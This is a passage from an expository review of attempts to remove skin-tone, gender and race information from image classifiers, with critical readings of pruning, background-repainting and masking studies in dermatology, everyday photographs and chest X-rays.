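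In VGG11, a convolutional network, the method deletes whole filters, which removes their responses to the lesion as well as to the skin. Paxton and colleagues deleted 229 filters, which reduced the network from 128.8 million weights to 107.9 million.

They also applied the method to a vision transformer in two ways. "Patch pruning" deletes some of the filters that turn each patch into a list of numbers. Despite the name, every patch remains, but its list shrinks to 336 numbers, less than half the original length. "Head pruning" deletes attention heads whose attention maps have negative skewness. Neither step hides any pixels from the network, and the remaining filters can learn to respond to skin tone during retraining.

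The tests used ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 images across eight diagnoses. The F1 score in the table combines the share of cases the classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. Paxton and colleagues add the differences in true and false positive rates instead of averaging them, so their equalised odds gaps are twice as large as they would be under the formula used for DSA.

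| | Accuracy | F1 score | Equalised odds gap (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, unpruned | 78% | 0.66 | 7.8 points |
| VGG11, pruned | 79% | 0.65 | 6.1 points |
| Transformer, unpruned | 82% | 0.73 | 8.2 points |
| Patch-embedding filters pruned | 82% | 0.72 | 7.9 points |
| Filters pruned, continued into first attention layer | 83% | 0.73 | 11.0 points |
| Heads pruned | 83% | 0.75 | 7.2 points |
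| Filters and heads pruned, all weights retrained | 83% | 0.74 | 8.1 points |
| Filters and heads pruned, patch embedding frozen | 83% | 0.73 | 7.1 points |

Pruning did not harm accuracy, and most pruned versions had a slightly smaller gap. When the researchers pruned both filters and heads and then retrained every weight, most of the improvement disappeared. They suggest that retraining overwrote the fairer patch embedding. Freezing the embedding did preserve the gain.

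The improvements are small compared with the likely variation between training runs. Paxton and colleagues also ran SCP-FairPrune, a method from *Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (Kong, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) that prunes the channels whose outputs best separate the groups. Its gap was 6.4 points with 229 channels switched off and 10.1 points with the same number deleted. Switching off a channel should affect predictions in nearly the same way as deleting it, so this 3.7-point difference suggests that chance could explain the 1.7-point improvement from skewness pruning.

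The skin-tone labels are also uncertain. Paxton and colleagues describe them as part of ISIC 2019, but Kong and colleagues, whose data split they adopted, used gender as the protected trait for ISIC 2019 and took skin tone from a different dataset. If someone estimated the labels from the images, the "dark" group may include many light-skinned patients photographed in poor light. Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues later criticized pruning methods for treating skin colour as a set of categories, in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025). Skewness pruning avoids categories during training, but its evaluation compares only "light" with "dark".

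### Comparing a diagnosis network with a skin-tone network

Ghadiri, Pagnucco and Song (2024) identify skin-related parts of a transformer more directly in *XTranPrune*. They train one network to diagnose the lesion and another, with the same architecture, to predict whether the skin is light or dark. Then they look for parts that matter for predicting skin tone but not for the diagnosis.

These parts are single entries in the attention maps, each linking two patches in one attention head. The method scores an entry by multiplying its gradient by a relevance score, found by tracing the prediction back through the network. It sets negative results to zero and averages the scores over many pictures.

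Out of every 100 entries, the method protects the 80 with the highest scores for diagnosis. Of the remaining 20, it deletes the 8 with the highest scores for skin tone. It then recalculates the scores and repeats both steps until fairness on the validation images stops improving.

Deleting an entry removes one connection between two positions, in one head of one layer. For instance, the top-left patch might no longer pass its content to the central patch through head 3, but could still do so through head 4 or by way of a third patch. The method removes the same connections for every picture, wherever the lesion is. The network still receives every patch, so the method does not hide any region.

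The comparison assumes that the same entry has a similar function in both networks. Head 3 can have different functions in separately trained networks, although this is less likely if both start from the same pretrained weights.

Ghadiri and colleagues tested XTranPrune on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 clinical photographs, with three classes of severity:

| | F1 score | F1 score in the worst skin-tone group | Equalised odds gap |
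|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned transformer | 76.1% | 58.6% | 0.195 |
| XTranPrune | 73.5% | 69.1% | 0.095 |

The gap halved and the worst-served group gained more than 10 points, at a cost of 2.6 points in the overall F1 score. This is a much larger fairness gain than skewness pruning achieved. On PAD-UFES-20, a collection of 2,298 pictures, the gap fell from 1.345 to 0.909 and the F1 score from 62.9% to 62.0%. (A gap above 1 cannot be an average of rate differences, so these figures are probably sums over the six diagnoses.)

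The results depended on the scoring method. When the researchers chose entries by their plain attention weights, the gap on Fitzpatrick17k was 0.137, and the F1 score of the worst group fell to 54.1%, lower than without pruning. With plain gradients, the gap rose to 0.323.

Classifiers do not always perform worse on darker skin in Fitzpatrick17k. Kong and colleagues found that an untreated network had an F1 score of 0.546 for dark skin and 0.473 for light skin, and Ghadiri and colleagues also treat lighter skin as the disadvantaged group.

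As with DSA, the main experiments on skewness pruning and XTranPrune do not include a probe, so the smaller gaps do not show that the pruned networks encode skin tone less strongly.

### Recolouring the skin

Another option is to change the colour of the surrounding skin. In *Achieving Fair Skin Lesion Detection through Skin Tone Normalization and Channel Pruning*, Wei and Chakraborti (2025) outline the lesion with a segmentation network and shift the remaining skin towards a darker ITA class. They train on both the recoloured and original images, then prune channels much as Kong and colleagues do, but for skin tone, age and gender together.

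Recolouring alone reduced the equalised odds gap for skin tone from 0.704 to 0.456, and adding pruning reduced it to 0.414. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 80.7%. However, the procedure produced very few pictures of dark skin. The researchers counted 7 pictures of Fitzpatrick type 4 skin among 10,015 before recolouring and 104 afterwards, and none were darker. Most of the recoloured pictures only moved from type 2 to type 3.

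The comparison with other methods is unreliable. It is supposed to use ISIC 2019, but the paper's skin-tone gaps for three competing methods match, to three decimals, those Kong and colleagues published for Fitzpatrick17k. The paper also lists a gap of 0.148 and an accuracy of 75% for what appears to be the same full method that it elsewhere lists at 0.414 and 80.7%.

### How CAMEO repaints the background

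CAMEO, which Attia and Mukherjee presented in September 2026, replaces the surrounding skin altogether, but only in training pictures. It uses the classifier's attribution maps to decide what to replace. The task is to separate melanomas from all other lesions in HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 dermoscopic pictures from Austria and Australia, mostly of light skin.

The researchers trained two ordinary classifiers for comparison. The full baseline learned from all the training pictures, 774 melanomas and 6,224 other lesions. The balanced baseline learned from the 774 melanomas and an equal number of other lesions. CAMEO starts with the same 1,548 pictures as the balanced baseline.

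The software first computes two attribution maps per picture from the balanced baseline, one with integrated gradients and one with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. A stability screen then checks whether the explanation depends on invisible details. The software adds faint random noise to the picture three times, recomputes a Grad-CAM map each time and measures its similarity to the original map, where 1 means identical. It labels the picture unstable if the average similarity is below 0.7, which happened with 744 of 3,000 pictures (24.8%).

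The screen keeps unstable pictures. A stable picture contributes one repainted copy, in one of the three skin tones closest to the original, while an unstable picture contributes two, in any of six tones. Attia and Mukherjee reason that an unstable map is a sign of reliance on the background, so the classifier needs more practice with varied backgrounds. But the software makes every mask in the same way, so the pictures with the least trustworthy masks contribute the most repainted copies. The researchers have not tested whether discarding the unstable pictures would work better.

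Stability also doesn't guarantee that a map is right, because a map can consistently highlight the wrong region. Grad-CAM++ did this with a ruler in the upper right corner of many pictures. In 52% of the pictures, more than 40% of the combined attribution score was near the border, away from most lesions.

To turn the maps into a lesion mask, the software sets all scores in the upper right corner to zero, averages the two maps and keeps the highest-scoring 40% of pixels. It then removes the outer margin, keeps the largest connected area and enlarges it slightly. Whatever the maps show, removing the margin pushes every mask towards the centre, where most lesions are.

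Next, a step called ChromaSwap leaves everything inside the mask unchanged and paints the rest in one of six synthetic skin tones, from very light to deep brown. It adds slight noise, blur and a brightness gradient so the new background resembles skin, and it softens the edge of the lesion. It treats melanomas and other lesions the same way.

Finally, the researchers train a new classifier on the original and repainted pictures. Each lesion now appears with the same label on different backgrounds, so background tone is a less useful clue to the diagnosis. The finished classifier receives whole, unaltered pictures. As with DSA, it can still use the surrounding skin, but its training should make this less likely.

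### Results on swapped backgrounds

CAMEO did about as well as the balanced baseline on 342 ordinary test pictures, half of them melanomas. Its accuracy was 0.836 against the baseline's 0.848, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and its AUC was 0.913 against 0.912.

Attia and Mukherjee placed each of 150 lesions on six synthetic skin tones. Changing the background changed the balanced baseline's decision in 19.8% of cases and CAMEO's in 5.4%. In one example, the baseline gave a harmless lesion a 46% probability of melanoma on its original background and 90% on a dark one, while CAMEO's estimate stayed at 9%.

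The researchers also swapped the background of each of the 342 test pictures once. Averaged over five training runs, this lowered the baseline's accuracy from 0.827 to 0.745, but CAMEO's only from 0.836 to 0.815.

These tests favour CAMEO because it was trained on the same kind of synthetic background. The baseline's changed decisions don't prove that it had learned to associate skin tone with melanoma, because it had seen few dark backgrounds and no painted ones, and classifiers often behave erratically on unfamiliar pictures.

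The masks are also inaccurate. Attia and Mukherjee compared them with 2,332 expert-drawn outlines and found an average overlap of 0.42, measured as the area both outlines share divided by the area that either covers. If the two outlines are equally large, this means the mask covers only about 59% of the lesion. Swapping the "background" then also paints over the other 41%, and a classifier may be right to change its decision when so much of the lesion is gone. Otsu thresholding, a simple standard method that marks the darkest area, achieved a better overlap of 0.55, but the researchers expect it to do worse on dark skin, where lesions stand out less.

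In ordinary pictures, 44% of CAMEO's Grad-CAM++ score fell inside the expert outline of the lesion, compared with 55% for the baseline, so these attribution maps do not show that CAMEO focuses more on the lesion. CAMEO's maps did change less than the baseline's when the background changed.

Realistic skin tones were unnecessary. A version with random backgrounds that did not imitate skin had an accuracy of 0.816 on the swapped pictures, against 0.810 for the main CAMEO model. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that the benefit comes from varying the background, not from the choice of colours. An earlier version that varied only the lesion's colour and brightness reached 0.792, but it trained on more pictures, so the comparison is not exact. Adversarial training against background brightness scored lower, at 0.734.

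The researchers also acknowledge that the attribution maps may contribute little to this robustness. They have not tried combining random backgrounds with masks from Otsu thresholding, which would be a much simpler method.

### New shortcuts from the fill

An early version of CAMEO painted the background a single flat colour. Its accuracy was 0.787 on the ordinary test pictures but only 0.564 on the swapped ones, where guessing would give 0.5. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that the flat colour had become a new shortcut. They added texture in the next version, which reached 0.787 on the swapped pictures.

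A classifier can use a flat fill as a shortcut to the diagnosis only if the fill is more common with one diagnosis than with the other. It probably was, because the researchers began treating both classes alike only in the final version. The next version also started from the weights of the balanced baseline, so it differed in more than texture. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the flat colour.

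Such a correlation arose in a later variant even with textured skin. The variant used all 6,998 training pictures and added repainted melanomas until both classes had 6,224 pictures. About seven in eight melanomas then had a synthetic background, while none of the other lesions did, so a classifier could get most of the training pictures right by recognising the synthetic background. The variant was 99% accurate on training pictures and 79.5% accurate on the ordinary test pictures, the largest difference of any version. Attia and Mukherjee attribute the gap to overfitting to the synthetic backgrounds.

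Bissoto and colleagues added black boxes equally often to both classes, but the boxes' size and position depended on the lesion and so still helped to predict the diagnosis. A developer who hides a region has to check whether the fill's frequency or shape varies between diagnoses.

### Results for patients with dark skin

Swapped backgrounds are a stand-in for the real question, which is whether the classifier works for people with dark skin. Attia and Mukherjee collected 100 dermoscopic pictures of such patients from the ISIC archive, half of them melanomas. They also divided these pictures by how closely their features resembled the training data, as measured inside the balanced baseline. They classed 63 as familiar and 37 as unfamiliar. The accuracies for the 37 follow from the other figures:

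| | Ordinary test pictures | 100 dark-skin pictures | 63 familiar | 37 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced baseline | 0.848 | 0.640 | 0.810 | 0.35 |
| CAMEO | 0.836 | 0.660 | 0.794 | 0.43 |
| Full baseline | 0.743 | 0.820 | 0.857 | 0.76 |
| Full data plus repainted melanomas | 0.795 | 0.630 | 0.778 | 0.38 |

CAMEO classified two more pictures correctly than the balanced baseline, which is no evidence of an improvement. The full baseline, which had no fairness treatment, classified 16 more correctly than CAMEO. On the familiar pictures, CAMEO was also worse than both baselines at ranking melanomas above other lesions, with an AUC of 0.676 against 0.796 for the balanced baseline and 0.861 for the full one.

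Attia and Mukherjee suggest that the full baseline benefited from training on a wider range of lesions, since balancing the classes meant discarding 5,450 pictures. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the variant with repainted melanomas trained on the same real pictures as the full baseline, yet its accuracy was 19 points lower. Adding synthetic backgrounds to one class seems to have cancelled the benefit of the extra data.

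The researchers argue that it is unfair to blame a classifier for failing on pictures unlike any in its training data, and they emphasise the results on the 63 familiar ones. Separating familiar from unfamiliar pictures helps explain the errors, but a patient with an unfamiliar picture still gets the wrong diagnosis. If pictures of dark-skinned patients are more often unfamiliar, leaving out the unfamiliar pictures removes part of the inequality from the measurement.

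A classifier that ignores the background can still perform poorly on patients with dark skin, because pigment also changes how the lesion looks. On dark skin, a lesion contrasts less with its surroundings, and inflammation that looks red on light skin may look purple, brown or grey. ChromaSwap copies the lesion unchanged, so a lesion from a light-skinned patient keeps its original colours on a dark brown background. The classifier learns to ignore the background but not what melanoma looks like on dark skin. Ignoring the surrounding skin could also make the lesion's colours harder to interpret.

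The rough masks limit the training as well as the test. If a mask misses part of the lesion, ChromaSwap paints over evidence that the classifier needs. A mask that includes healthy skin leaves a patch of the original tone in the repainted picture, so the classifier can still learn from that tone.

The 100 pictures also differ from the training data in ways unrelated to skin colour. They come from other clinics, and HAM10000 consists mainly of flat, early-stage lesions. The balanced baseline's drop from 0.848 to 0.640 reflects all these differences together. To measure the effect of skin colour, the researchers would need pictures of similar lesions on light-skinned patients from the same clinics. Without them, the experiment cannot show how large the gap between light and dark skin was, or whether CAMEO reduced it.

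## What the rest of the image still reveals

Researchers have judged most masks for faces and skin lesions by fairness gaps or attribution maps, which do not show whether the masked picture still reveals the protected trait. To test this directly, researchers can mask every picture in a dataset, train a new network, called a probe, to predict the trait from what is left, and test it on masked pictures it has not seen. Training the probe on masked pictures matters because a probe trained on whole pictures can fail on masked ones just because they look unfamiliar. It also lets the probe learn to use weaker cues once the obvious ones are gone.

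### Gender in everyday photographs

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran this test on COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs. They define a "gender artifact" as any visual cue that correlates with the gender labels, that a classifier can learn, and that a person can understand. Their main probe was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, which they retrained for each kind of masking. They report AUC as a percentage, with 50% equivalent to guessing.

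The probe predicts the gender that other people assigned to someone, using only two categories, because the people in the pictures did not state their own. For COCO, the researchers took gender from the captions. They labelled a picture "female" if two of its five captions contained a word such as "woman" or "girl", and discarded pictures whose captions mentioned both genders. These labels match annotators' explicit judgements 85.4% of the time. For OpenImages, annotators labelled the gender they perceived.

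| What the probe received | COCO | OpenImages | Remaining cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% | 81.1% | All |
| Face covered | 92.0% | 79.8% | Hair, body, clothes, surroundings |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% | – | Appearance and shape |
| Person cut out along the outline | 79.6% | – | Surroundings and silhouette |
| Person covered by a box | 70.8% | 63.1% | Surroundings, size and position of the box |
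| White silhouette on black | 74.8% | – | Shape, size and position |
| 17 points on the body | 64.8% | – | Pose, size and position |
| White box on black | 58.0% | 62.2% | Size, proportions and position |
| Average colour of the picture | 58.0% | 59.1% | Three numbers |
| List of objects present | 75.4% | 63.3% | Types of object |

Covering the face made little difference. Cutting out the whole person had a much larger effect, but the probe still reached an AUC of 79.6%. In the captioning experiment of Burns and colleagues, the program may have favoured "man" only because men were more common in its training data. That ratio can't explain the probe's result, because a probe that relied on it alone would have an AUC of 50%. The masked COCO pictures must therefore contain evidence of gender. The results also hardly changed when Meister and colleagues used equal numbers of men and women.

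Some of this evidence is in the mask itself. A white silhouette on a black background gives 74.8%, since it can show long hair or a skirt. Covering the person with a box hides the silhouette but also covers more of the surroundings, including things the person is holding. The experiment does not separate these two possible causes of the fall from 79.6% to 70.8%.

The box also provides some information, because women fill 18% of the picture on average and men 13%. But a probe given the box without any surroundings reached only 58.0%, so most of the 70.8% probably comes from what is around the person. Where the box sits matters little, since a probe given only the position of its centre reached 51.5%.

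Pose is another cue. A probe reached 64.8% using 17 points on the body, such as shoulders and knees. When the researchers scaled all the figures to the same size and centred them, a simpler network still reached 58.0%. The figures it rated most likely to be men were small and in motion, often playing a sport, while those it rated most likely to be women were larger and standing still.

The least expected cue is average colour, which a developer cannot outline and remove because it comes from the whole picture. Meister and colleagues reduced each picture to its mean red, green and blue values, and a weighted sum of these predicted gender with an AUC of 58.0%. They suggest this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-ups and generally have lighter skin. Colour also mattered when the researchers shrank the pictures to 28 by 28 pixels. The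 AUC was 61.9% in colour but 51.9% in shades of grey.

These AUCs are easier to interpret as rates of correct guesses. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for men and women, and there are equally many of each, an AUC of 93.4% corresponds to about 86% correct guesses, 70.8% to about 65%, and 58.0% to about 56%. Although the box removes much of the information about gender, under these assumptions a classifier that guessed gender from the boxed pictures alone would still have a demographic parity gap of about 30 percentage points.

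To measure the role of objects, the researchers gave a simple model a list of which of COCO's 80 object types appeared in each picture. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were the strongest predictors of men, and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears were the strongest predictors of women. With only the 14 most gendered objects, the model reached an AUC of 72.1%, compared with 58.0% for ten objects chosen at random. Ties and handbags are usually on the person, so these scores don't measure the background alone.

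Meister and colleagues conclude that removing all gender cues from image datasets is "largely infeasible", because some of them are needed for the task. This is convincing for object recognition, because a correct list of objects reveals gender. The argument is weaker for other targets, such as hair colour. A developer can remove a sports field from the image without losing anything relevant to hair colour, although the hair would still reveal gender.

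The lower figures for OpenImages do not prove that its pictures reveal less. A probe trained on COCO reached 91.2% on whole OpenImages pictures, ten points more than the probe trained on OpenImages, so the OpenImages probe must have missed much of the evidence. Cues in the surroundings transferred less well. With the person covered by a box, a COCO probe reached 60.7% on OpenImages, and an OpenImages probe reached 57.9% on COCO. Both results are better than guessing, so the two collections share some cues, but others seem specific to one collection.

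Meister and colleagues stress that AUC does not measure fairness and that a detectable cue does not prove harm. They also question whether "gender" is the right name for what such a probe predicts, since it may be predicting the gender label of the kind of person most likely to hold an umbrella.

### A mask trained to hide gender

Covering the whole person also hides things that the classifier may need. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) instead trains a network to decide which pixels to hide. This network, a U-Net, outputs a value for every pixel to form a mask M, and the system multiplies the picture X by M to get the masked picture X̂. A second network, the critic, tries to predict gender from X̂, and a third tries to recognise the objects in it.

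The critic learns to predict gender as well as possible. The U-Net and the object classifier learn to lower

β |X − X̂| + L_objects(X̂) − λ L_gender(X̂)

The first term of the loss is the difference between the original and the masked picture, which discourages unnecessary masking. The second is the error in recognising objects. The third is the critic's error with a minus sign, so the loss falls when the critic does worse. A larger λ gives more weight to hiding gender, and a larger β gives more weight to leaving the picture intact. The method needs gender labels for training but no outlines of people.

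When Wang and colleagues tested the method on COCO, they measured how much the object classifier's outputs revealed about gender, but not what the masked pictures revealed. They trained an attacker to guess gender from the classifier's scores for the different objects. They used equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The F1 score measures how well the classifier recognised objects.

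| | Gender guessed correctly | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 70.5% | 53.8% |
| Face blacked out | 69.5% | 51.8% |
| Person blurred | 68.2% | 50.3% |
| Person blacked out along the outline | 65.7% | 48.7% |
| Person covered by a black box | 64.0% | 41.8% |
| Learned mask | 68.5% | 52.8% |

Even with the person completely blacked out, the attacker guessed gender correctly almost two thirds of the time. Part of this leakage is unavoidable, because an attacker can guess gender correctly 67.7% of the time from the true object labels alone. Wang and colleagues therefore added random errors to the true labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions, then measured leakage again. Without masking, the classifier's predictions leaked 9.9 percentage points more than these labels. Wang and colleagues call this excess "bias amplification".

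The learned mask reduced the excess by about a fifth, to 8.0 points. Blacking out people along their outlines reduced it to 6.0 and boxes reduced it to 5.3, but both did more damage to object recognition. Using a critic on the network's internal features instead of masking pixels was more successful.

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the leakage by choosing the training pictures. They selected pictures of 3,078 men and 3,078 women in which each object appeared about equally often with both. The correct labels then revealed almost nothing about gender. An attacker guessing gender from them was right 53.2% of the time, compared with 63.2% when using the classifier's outputs. Wang and colleagues think the classifier relied on things that COCO does not label, which therefore can't be balanced. In their example, a dataset has equally many men and women cooking. If children often appear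 in cooking pictures, and more often with women, a classifier could use the children as a cue and label too many women as cooking.

Wang and colleagues looked at example pictures and concluded that the mask covers selected parts that reveal gender. It sometimes hid only the face, sometimes clothing, and sometimes the whole person. Meister and colleagues later trained a mask with the same method and found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed from COCO pictures were in the background, while 23.2% were on people. The mask removed 20.4% of the background on average, with large differences between pictures.

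The background usually fills most of a picture, which makes the 76.8% less surprising. If people take up 15% of a picture, hiding 20.4% of the background hides 17.3% of the picture. If this is 76.8% of all the hidden pixels, the other hidden pixels cover 5.2% of the picture, or about 35% of the area showing people. In this rough calculation, the mask still hides a larger share of the people than of their surroundings.

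The audit shows that the mask removes a lot besides people. The objects it affected most often were giraffes, trains, elephants, buses and horses, all of which the classifier is supposed to recognise. Meister and colleagues suggest that people may be riding or touching them. Their size may also contribute, since any mask that hides a fifth of the background is likely to cover part of something as large as a train.

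### Race in chest X-rays

People can usually understand why the background in a photograph of a street or a kitchen is a clue to gender. Chest X-rays are a harder case because networks can predict patients' self-reported race from them, although radiologists cannot. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reported this finding, and the same group published a revised version as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022).

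In one study, the best network recognised Black, White and Asian patients with AUCs of about 0.98 on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Networks trained on one hospital's X-rays also recognised race in X-rays from other hospitals.

In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues tested region removal directly. They divided each MIMIC-CXR image into a three-by-three grid and, for each cell, trained a network on images with that cell blacked out. The AUC for distinguishing White patients from all others was 90% without the top centre cell and 91% without any one of the other eight. The same type of network reached 94% on whole images.

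Even this small loss may not be due to the missing cell. It was almost the same whichever cell was blacked out, although some cells contain far more information than others. In a related series of tests that filtered out coarse or fine detail, the AUC was also 91% when only a narrow band of fine detail was removed. The training runs in these series may have been unable to exceed about 91%, in which case blacking out a cell did not lower the AUC.

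They also did the reverse, enlarging a single cell to full size and training a network on that alone:

| One cell alone | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| Middle | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| Bottom | 75% | 60% | 75% |

The researchers' claim that one ninth of the picture was in most cases almost as good as all of it fits the top row at best. But every cell of the grid revealed something about race, and removing the top centre cell hardly affected performance, so the other cells must repeat most of its information. A developer who hid the most revealing cell would achieve almost nothing. The networks also did about as well without any one corner, so they were probably not relying on the markers that technicians place in the corners of X-rays, which might differ between groups.

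Two further experiments used a network trained on whole pictures, without retraining it. In the first, software separated the lungs from the rest of the picture, and the researchers tested the network on each part:

| | Asian patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Everything except the lungs | 87% | 85% | 87% |
| Lungs only | 68% | 74% | 73% |

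The parts outside the lungs revealed more than the lungs did, and a developer who wants to detect lung disease could hide them. But the lungs alone still gave AUCs of 68% to 74%, and a network retrained on pictures of lungs would probably have done better.

In the second experiment, the researchers used a rectangle to cover the regions the network had relied on most, as highlighted by Grad-CAM. The preprint's text gives the remaining AUC as above 86%, but its table lists 88% for Asian patients and 79% for both Black and White patients. The journal version reports 67% or more. The exact effect is therefore uncertain, but the network did clearly better than guessing in every version.

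Degrading the whole picture did not remove the information either, unless the damage was severe. Shrinking the X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC at 95% or higher, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was 63% to 66%. Networks also did well on pictures filtered so heavily that the group's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. When the researchers capped the brightness to hide differences in bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still 96%, though they acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

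Gichoya and colleagues conclude that making a medical classifier "colorblind" by removing features could be impossible. Their experiments support this for simple masks and filters, but they did not test masks trained to hide race. They note that they did not establish any new disparity in how well models diagnose patients of different races.

All these experiments on photographs and X-rays used convolutional networks that are now several years old. Their age matters less when estimating what a masked picture reveals, because a stronger probe can only raise the estimate. Leakage from a trained classifier, such as the 70.5% that Wang and colleagues measured, depends on the classifier, so it could be higher or lower in current models.

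### Positioning, equipment and disease

If information about race is spread across an X-ray, its source may be something that affects the whole image. Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible sources and ruled out most of them as the main one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 55%, and a list of diagnoses reached at most 61%. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached 65%.

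However, the AUC fell to 75% when they trained a network on X-rays selected so that diseases were equally common in every group. Visible signs of disease may therefore help the network more than the list of diagnoses suggests. But selecting X-rays this way usually means discarding many of them, so the network may also have done worse because it had less training data.

The way an X-ray is taken may also reveal race. Patients who can stand are usually X-rayed from behind, while those in bed are X-rayed from the front with a portable machine. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links technical settings to race prediction, and Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe view direction as a major contributor. If one racial group is more often X-rayed in bed, anything that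 shows the direction becomes a proxy for race. The direction changes the apparent size and position of structures throughout the chest, so there is no single region to mask.

Gichoya and colleagues had argued against such explanations. Race prediction still worked on X-rays from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, and they presumed that the hospitals behind two of their datasets took X-rays in the same way for all races. But the same machine can take pictures from different directions, so using the same equipment does not rule these explanations out.

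Sutariya and Petersen also cite an experiment that predicted race from a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. Like the average colour in COCO, this count contains no information about where anything is in the picture. Masking a region would change the count, but it might still predict race.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes three visible features linked to a network's predictions of race. More conspicuous bones made the network more likely to predict that a patient was Black, while larger upper lungs and higher collarbones made it less likely to. Such cues can be hard to explain even after they are found. The study's expert panel suspected that the collarbones reflected the direction of the view, since they appear higher in bedside images. But that explanation and the panel's other one, a curvature of the spine associated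 with low bone density, would both have predicted the opposite effect.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models in *RadDiff* to describe how two sets of X-rays differ. They trained a small vision transformer to classify patients as White, Black or Asian, which it did with about 75% accuracy. They then selected the X-rays that it classified as White or Asian with more than 95% confidence. Their system proposed differences between these two sets and ranked the differences by how well they matched all the X-rays.

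Many of the differences concerned medical devices. For example, the system more often found implanted catheters ending at a particular point near the heart in the White group. In the Asian group, seven of the top ten differences described normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction depends largely on non-biological factors.

The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. The system describes differences between the selected pictures, but the researchers did not remove the devices to check whether the transformer needed them. The system also uses the vocabulary of radiology reports, so it may be unable to name subtle differences that radiologists never write about. On test cases with known answers, its top description was right 47% of the time. The list of diagnoses used by Gichoya and colleagues also included whether the patient had a support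 device, yet it predicted race poorly, although the type and position of the devices might reveal more than their presence.

Current medical imaging models retain traces of the equipment used. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on such models' internal features identified the manufacturer of the X-ray machine, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy and the institution, out of 37, with 46.6% accuracy. These figures do not concern race, but where hospitals or machines serve different racial groups, the same features could act as proxies for it.

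Race may also be harder to predict from other kinds of medical images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other hospitals, but were worse at predicting race, and those predictions did not transfer well. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race by predicting known differences between the patient groups. If so, the race information would depend on which patients were in the dataset, and hiding part of the heart would not address the cause.

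### Cropping X-rays to the lungs

Sutariya and Petersen tested whether removing everything around the lungs makes a disease classifier less informative about race. They trained one version on whole MIMIC-CXR pictures, one on pictures with the area outside the lungs masked, and one on pictures cropped to a rectangle around the lungs. They left a margin around the lungs when masking, to keep useful context. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer to predict race from its features. The table gives AUCs for new patients from MIMIC-CXR and for patients from CheXpert, a collection that played no part in training:

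| | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Disease, MIMIC-CXR | Disease, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 63.9% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 74.2% |
| Masked | 63.0% | 56.6% | 75.9% | 69.6% |
| Cropped | 64.1% | 59.3% | 76.3% | 73.8% |

Race was much less readable here, even from whole pictures, than in a similar test by Banerjee and colleagues, whose disease classifier gave AUCs of 80% to 86%. Unlike that test, Sutariya and Petersen's used only frontal views and one picture per patient, and its MIMIC-CXR test set had the same number of examples of each disease for every racial group. Some of the higher figures may therefore have come from differences in disease or in how the X-rays were taken.

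Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce the encoding of race while preserving diagnostic performance. On MIMIC-CXR, however, cropping did not change how well race could be predicted. The reduction appeared only on CheXpert, which was tested using a final layer trained on another hospital's patients. Cropping may have removed information about race, or it may have left cues that differ more between hospitals. Training a new final layer on CheXpert could distinguish these explanations.

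Masking made race harder to detect in CheXpert images than cropping did, but it also made the diagnoses worse. It did not make them more equal across racial groups, whose diagnostic AUC differed by an average of 7.9 percentage points with masking and 7.8 without it.

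## When leftover information leads to unequal treatment

A picture can reveal a trait that the classifier never uses, so being able to predict the trait from a masked picture does not prove unequal treatment. Debates about leftover information often run three claims together, although each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The trait can be read from the image | A probe predicts the trait for people it has not seen |
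| The decision depends on the trait | The decision changes when the trait changes and everything else stays the same |
| The dependence harms a group | The group suffers more errors, and removing the dependence reduces them |

Neither of the first two claims implies the next. For example, a classifier may depend on skin colour to interpret a rash correctly, which helps patients.

### Changing skin colour in face pictures

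Researchers studying programs that guess gender from portraits were able to change a trait almost on its own, which is rare. Buolamwini and Gebru had found that three commercial programs were much less accurate for dark-skinned women than for anyone else. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM investigated whether skin colour was the reason in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). They collected 1,204 portraits of members of parliament from African and European countries and tested IBM's Watson classifier on them. It was right for 82.5% of dark-skinned women, 98.5% of light-skinned women and more than 99% of men in both groups.

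The researchers used a colour space that separates brightness from hue. In these evenly lit portraits, hue hardly differed between light and dark skin, so changing the brightness was enough to change the skin tone. One method finds the most common brightness among the skin pixels and adds a constant to move it to a target level. If the most common value is 90 and the target is 150, it adds 60. The other method, optimal transport, reshapes the whole range of skin brightness to match another person's while altering the picture as little as possible. Its results look more realistic but take up to a minute each, so the researchers used only ten target tones.

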